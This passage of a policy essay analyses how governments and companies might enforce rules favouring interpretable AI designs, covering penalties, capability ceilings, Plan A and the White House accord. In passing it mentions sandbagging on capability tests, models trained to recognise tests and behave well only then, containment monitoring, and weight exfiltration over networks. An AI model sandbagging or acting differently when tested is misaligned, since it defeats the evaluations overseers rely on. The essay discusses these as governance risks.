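- What counts as checkable. An inspector can't pass or fail a model for being "interpretable". A standard such as "short written rules account for at least 90% of the nonzero weights" is testable, though the best sparse network so far manages 15%.
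- Whom the rule binds. It has to cover every developer that trails by less than the lag a redesign causes, since any of them could overtake. If methods improve sixfold a year, that lag is five months at *k* = 2 and 15 months at *k* = 10. The US lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, so an agreement among US developers might be enough at *k* = 2 but not at *k* = 10.
- How anyone verifies compliance, including for models that a company uses only in its own research.
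- What happens to violators.
- When the limits lift, and who decides.

It is easy to set penalties too low. In the two-developer example, where the whole prize is worth 100, a developer that rushes alone can expect 72, compared with 49 if both redesign. If inspectors catch it early and only make it start the redesign level with its rival, it still gets 49, so it loses nothing by trying to cheat. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 23. To deter even a developer that expects its rival to cheat, the product has to exceed about 30.

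| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the rival complies | Penalty needed if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 34 |
| 50% | 46 | 60 |
| 10% | 230 | 302 |

If cheating had a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty needed to deter it would be more than twice the value of the prize, which few companies could pay. An agreement therefore depends heavily on what inspectors can see, which varies with the kind of rule.

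### Speed limits, required designs and standards of evidence

To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors would count chips, read power meters and compare training logs with what the developer declared. A developer could evade the limit by hiding chips, splitting one large run into several small ones, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. It could also obey the limit and still make its models more capable by improving its methods. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

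A flat compute limit also favours opaque designs. If *k* is 100 and the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the best checkable model a developer may train is only as good as an opaque one trained with 10²⁴. To allow equally good models of both designs, the limit would have to be 100 times higher for checkable ones.

A ceiling on capability avoids this problem, because a developer may use as much compute as it likes to reach the ceiling. A developer that redesigns keeps its position as long as the ceiling lasts longer than the lag. But an opaque model at the ceiling is just as legal, so the rule rewards delay without rewarding legibility. Inspectors would also have to test the models themselves, and a developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on those tests.

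An agreement that required a particular architecture would reward legibility directly. Inspectors would examine code and weights, and for a sparse network they could start by counting the weights that are zero. However, if 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a network with ten trillion weights still has ten billion connections, far more than anyone has managed to keep readable. A developer could therefore comply with the rule using a network nobody can follow, or show inspectors a readable model while using an opaque one elsewhere for the real work. The requirement could also lock the industry into one design. If governments had prescribed sparse networks in 2025, they would have committed developers to a design whose inventors doubt it will ever reach the frontier.

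Governments could instead allow any design that meets a standard of evidence. Before using a model for a given purpose, a developer would have to show that the probability of a specified failure is below a set figure. Inspectors would examine the developer's argument, repeat some of the tests and have a computer check any proofs. A developer might evade the rule by defining the failure narrowly, choosing easy tests, or training the model to recognise tests and behave well in them.

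Whether a limit on failure rates rewards checkable designs depends on how strict it is. To show by testing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is easy. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion, and the tests count only if they resemble real use. A developer that can prove from the model's structure that it meets the limit needs none of these tests. A lenient limit would therefore leave opaque models with their full advantage, while a strict one could give checkable designs an advantage that no rival can match by spending more on tests.

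The AI Futures Project has suggested that a rule of this kind might lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In its worked example, which Gan uses for calibration, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both probabilities are judgements, and the example doesn't require any particular design.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

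Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would accomplish much less. A lone pause would mainly change who leads, without starting the wider deliberation that the company considers missing. If the least cautious developers caught up during the pause, everyone might be less safe.

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs are general-purpose. The same chips can serve customers or train a successor, and the building that houses them looks the same from outside either way. The incentive to cheat is also stronger, because a developer that keeps training while the others pause could take the lead. Verification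 for weapons took decades to develop, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time for AI.

Critics have attacked both Anthropic's sincerity and the idea itself. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accusing the company of warning about the danger and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the offer a rhetorical play before the company's stock market debut. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which is some evidence that it will accept a small delay.

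A more basic objection, from the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), is that the governments that complied could not make a powerful government stop cheating, even if everyone could see it. A pause that worked would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Sanctions or the threat of resuming the race might deter some cheating, but neither is much use against a country that expects to win soon.

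The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that an AI that keeps rewriting its own algorithms might develop an architecture whose mathematics people can't understand. A pause would only postpone this. If its rivals resumed with their old designs, a developer that had spent the pause making its design checkable would still need *k* times as much compute as they do.

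### What six companies signed at the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

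The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

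Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

Public promises can still have legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that breaks its promises. For instance, the commission could act against a company that announced an audit and never held one. It could not use the accord against a company for racing, because nobody promised to slow down.

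A company can satisfy all four layers with an opaque model, because its auditor has to check whether the controls work as intended, which doesn't require understanding the network. A checkable redesign would therefore give a signatory no advantage under the accord. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. Legislators who wanted to set a standard of evidence could build on the outside audits, as long as the government rather than the company chose the auditor.

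### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much stronger common rule. Its "Plan A" is a year-by-year scenario in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release in July, along with the group's reasoning that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

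The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres, and move the chips into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. The plan's creators estimate that each government could account for 98.5% of the other's chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but they think it could be ready in one or two years.

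Neither government has to trust the other. China would have its own reason to sign, because it is behind and the agreement would amount to an enforced tie. Companies would keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising it when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use a very large number of these systems to work on alignment.

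The same group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes what inspectors and the public would see. New models could come only from research data centres, while other data centres could only run approved models. Inside the research centres, one database would hold model weights and other secrets that nobody may read directly. Another would hold code, experiments, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and any material that left the building would become public. Outsiders could also buy compute in the research centres and run experiments on unfinished models, as the companies' own researchers do.

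The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second to keep the weights from leaking out with everything else. At that rate, a thief who had the whole connection could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 12 days, so Alexander's claim that copying the weights out over the network would take decades can't be right for a model of ordinary size. The protection would have to come mostly from checking what goes out, and the public record would at least help investigators find a theft later.

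The group calls this arrangement "total research transparency" and compares it with other versions. In one, government auditors work inside a secure area and release edited reports. In a stricter one, researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send information out. The group guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% with edited reports and 14% under the strictest version. It still prefers full transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Without full transparency, regulators would have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate, or on a small group of auditors that a company could outwit.

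### Does Plan A lead to interpretable AI?

Plan A would change which designs companies find worth pursuing. The transparency plan's example is "neuralese", or reasoning without words. Many researchers think losing readable reasoning would be a shame, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does. If every experiment were public, a company would see any serious attempt at once and wouldn't need its own programme. A company that went ahead anyway would make its models harder to monitor and immediately have to share the advantage it gained.

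The transparency plan argues that government audits alone would not have this effect. A company could keep its results from rivals, so it would have a reason to study neuralese again, and perhaps even to persuade the auditors that neuralese is safer than it sounds.

Regulators under Plan A would also decide which algorithms to allow. The group expects them to face, for example, a new architecture that learns from less data and is more interpretable. This design would be easier to check but could also speed up progress, so regulators would not automatically allow it.

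*Introducing Plan A* contains the clearest mention of a redesign. In the best case Alexander describes, researchers would move from today's machine-learning systems to a more mathematical kind of AI, then prove that it is aligned or at least accepts correction. Under Plan A, checkable AI is therefore a possible result of the extra time, but not a requirement. Until then, safety would rest mainly on containing the AIs in guarded data centres, where other AIs and people would watch what they do.

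In that best case, opaque AIs as capable as the best human experts would do most of the work designing their checkable replacement. Computer-checked proofs would let people verify the replacement without trusting those AIs, but only for properties somebody has managed to write down.

### How the agreement could fail

Suppose inspectors miss 1.5% of a country's chips, or about one sixty-seventh, and that training a dangerous system today would take all of the country's chips. If the hidden project's methods improved sixfold a year, it could train that system on the missed chips after 2.3 years. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade. Under the same simple assumptions, that would mean methods improving no more than about 1.5-fold a year. Slowing algorithmic research is therefore as important to Plan A as finding the chips. Full transparency helps by weakening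 companies' incentive to look for better algorithms, but it also reveals most of the ones they do find to the secret project.

A method that needs very little compute would be worse, because inspectors could not find the cheaters. Moving from a data centre with 100,000 chips to a university cluster with 100 requires a thousandfold reduction, which would take 3.9 years if efficiency improved sixfold each year and 17 years if it improved 1.5-fold. A single discovery could shorten either period. Alexander accepts that agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible once academic hardware is enough, and gives this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades.

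Agreements also collapse for political reasons. Alexander points out that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A collapsed, the race would resume, possibly with many more chips than before. The plan addresses this risk through deterrence, since each country could destroy the compute the other had built under the agreement. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* presents this as one of the plan's four principles.

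That answer makes small disputes dangerous. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how regulators might bind companies, but not how the two governments would decide what to prohibit. In the scenario, they disagree in 2031 over a Chinese company's preliminary research results. Two countries that could each cripple the other's economy would want to know, before signing, how they would resolve such a dispute. A requirement for checkable designs would produce many of them, because the two governments' experts could disagree in good faith about whether a particular network is interpretable enough, and each government would want its own companies to pass.

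### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

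Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. It would cover the activity where a hidden fault could do the most damage, and would leave most commercial AI alone. But lawmakers would have to decide where assistance ends and self-improvement begins. People supervise Claude's current work at Anthropic, so a law against full autonomy would not affect it, but a law against AI leading any research would stop a good part of it.

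A complete ban would also make a redesign harder, because an AI that builds a more checkable successor is improving itself too, so people would have to do that work without its help. Congress could exempt successors that meet a standard of evidence, which would reward developers for making them legible. Either version would bind only developers subject to US law. At *k* = 10 or more, Chinese developers a few months behind would have time to overtake them.

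### May competitors agree to slow down?

Companies might prefer to make an agreement among themselves rather than wait for Congress or a treaty, but competition law makes this risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to develop products more slowly looks much like a promise to produce less.

A good motive may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was harmful. European competition law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on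 cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

Developers have several lawful ways around the antitrust problem. They can jointly ask a government for a rule that binds them all, since US law allows competitors to lobby together. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow one gain a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an exemption for agreements about AI safety.

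Joint safety standards and research are usually easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because they may produce better products. A shared test for checkable designs would therefore carry less legal risk than an agreement to slow down, as long as companies didn't use the test to shut out smaller competitors.

### Paying for the redesign

Governments could also lower the penalty without restricting anyone, by giving compute to developers of checkable models. Suppose a developer has $1 billion for training and *k* is 10. Another $4 billion would reduce its effective penalty to 2. Under Gan's assumptions, redesigning is then slightly better than rushing, even against a rival that rushes. At *k* = 100, the same result would take another $49 billion for each new model. Governments would also need to subsidize running the model for as long as customers used it.

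Shared research would help more if it lowered *k*, because every later model would benefit. One precedent is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 US chip companies formed in 1987, with about $100 million a year from the Department of Defense. Its members worked together on manufacturing methods while still competing on products. A similar consortium could build efficient software for sparse networks, test chips that handle them well, and publish the results. But this would take time, and nobody knows whether *k* can fall far enough.

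Liability penalizes developers after the damage is done, which gives them a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. A company with a checkable design might find it easier to show that it had taken care. Liability does much less to prevent a catastrophe, in which the company would lose everything anyway and couldn't pay its victims. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something far worse. If only one such accident in ten led to a successful claim, the damages would have to be ten times as large to influence the company's decision as much as if every accident did.

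A government could use procurement rules to favor checkable designs with its own spending. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes national rules that build on developers' voluntary commitments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists a "procurement gate" among the blueprint's main requirements, along with evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, but objects that these requirements depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't mention. A gate for checkable designs would have the same weakness, because officials can't refuse to buy uncheckable models until someone has defined "uncheckable."

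An ordinary procurement rule covers only the product the government buys, so a company could sell the government a checkable model and use an opaque one to build its next generation. The rule would reach further if the government bought only from developers whose internal research models were also checkable. But a leading developer might well give up government sales to keep the benefits of an opaque research model.

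### What would remove the penalty for going first?

At a high *k*, the most promising agreement combines a ceiling on capability with a strict standard of evidence for going above it. Suppose both last at least three years and bind every developer less than three years behind. If *k* is 100 and methods improve sixfold a year, a developer that starts a redesign at the ceiling gets back to it after about 2.6 years, and rivals with opaque models have to wait in the meantime. When the ceiling rises, having redesigned first is an advantage, because the developer with the checkable model can supply the evidence and continue, while the others have to stop until they can do the same.

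The timing depends on methods for checkable designs continuing to improve. If the agreement slowed that improvement to threefold a year, the lag would grow to 4.2 years and the ceiling would have to last longer. Regulators would therefore need to limit capability while leaving research on checkable designs unrestricted, or even funding it.

The strict standard could apply only to AI that works on its successors. Plan A already puts such systems in its highest risk class and keeps them in the research data centres. Developers could then keep serving customers with opaque models below the ceiling, so having a checkable model that costs ten or a hundred times as much to run wouldn't lose them sales. Inspectors would still need access to internal models, and penalties would have to exceed what a cheater can expect to gain.

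If the ceiling came without the standard of evidence, developers would wait and then race again with the designs they had. The standard without a ceiling would work only if it applied from the start, because opaque models could otherwise be years ahead before anyone enforced it. The White House accord adds audits but includes neither the ceiling nor the standard. A flat compute limit would make the redesign even less attractive. Publishing all research would reduce the reward for racing, but a company that skipped the redesign would still have cheaper models to sell.

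This combination has a serious weakness. Nobody can yet give strong evidence about how a large general-purpose model will behave, so a strict standard would at first effectively ban going above the ceiling. Each year that no model passed, companies and governments would press for a weaker standard, and if they got one, opaque models could pass too. Regulators could make the standard easier to defend by starting with narrow properties that engineers can already prove, such as limits on what a research AI can access, and adding harder ones as methods improve.

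At *k* = 2, a much lighter agreement might be enough. A subsidy equal to the developer's own compute budget would cancel the training penalty, and published designs and a procurement rule could offset some of the remaining disadvantage. Governments that can't agree on a ceiling could still pay for research that might bring *k* down to 2.
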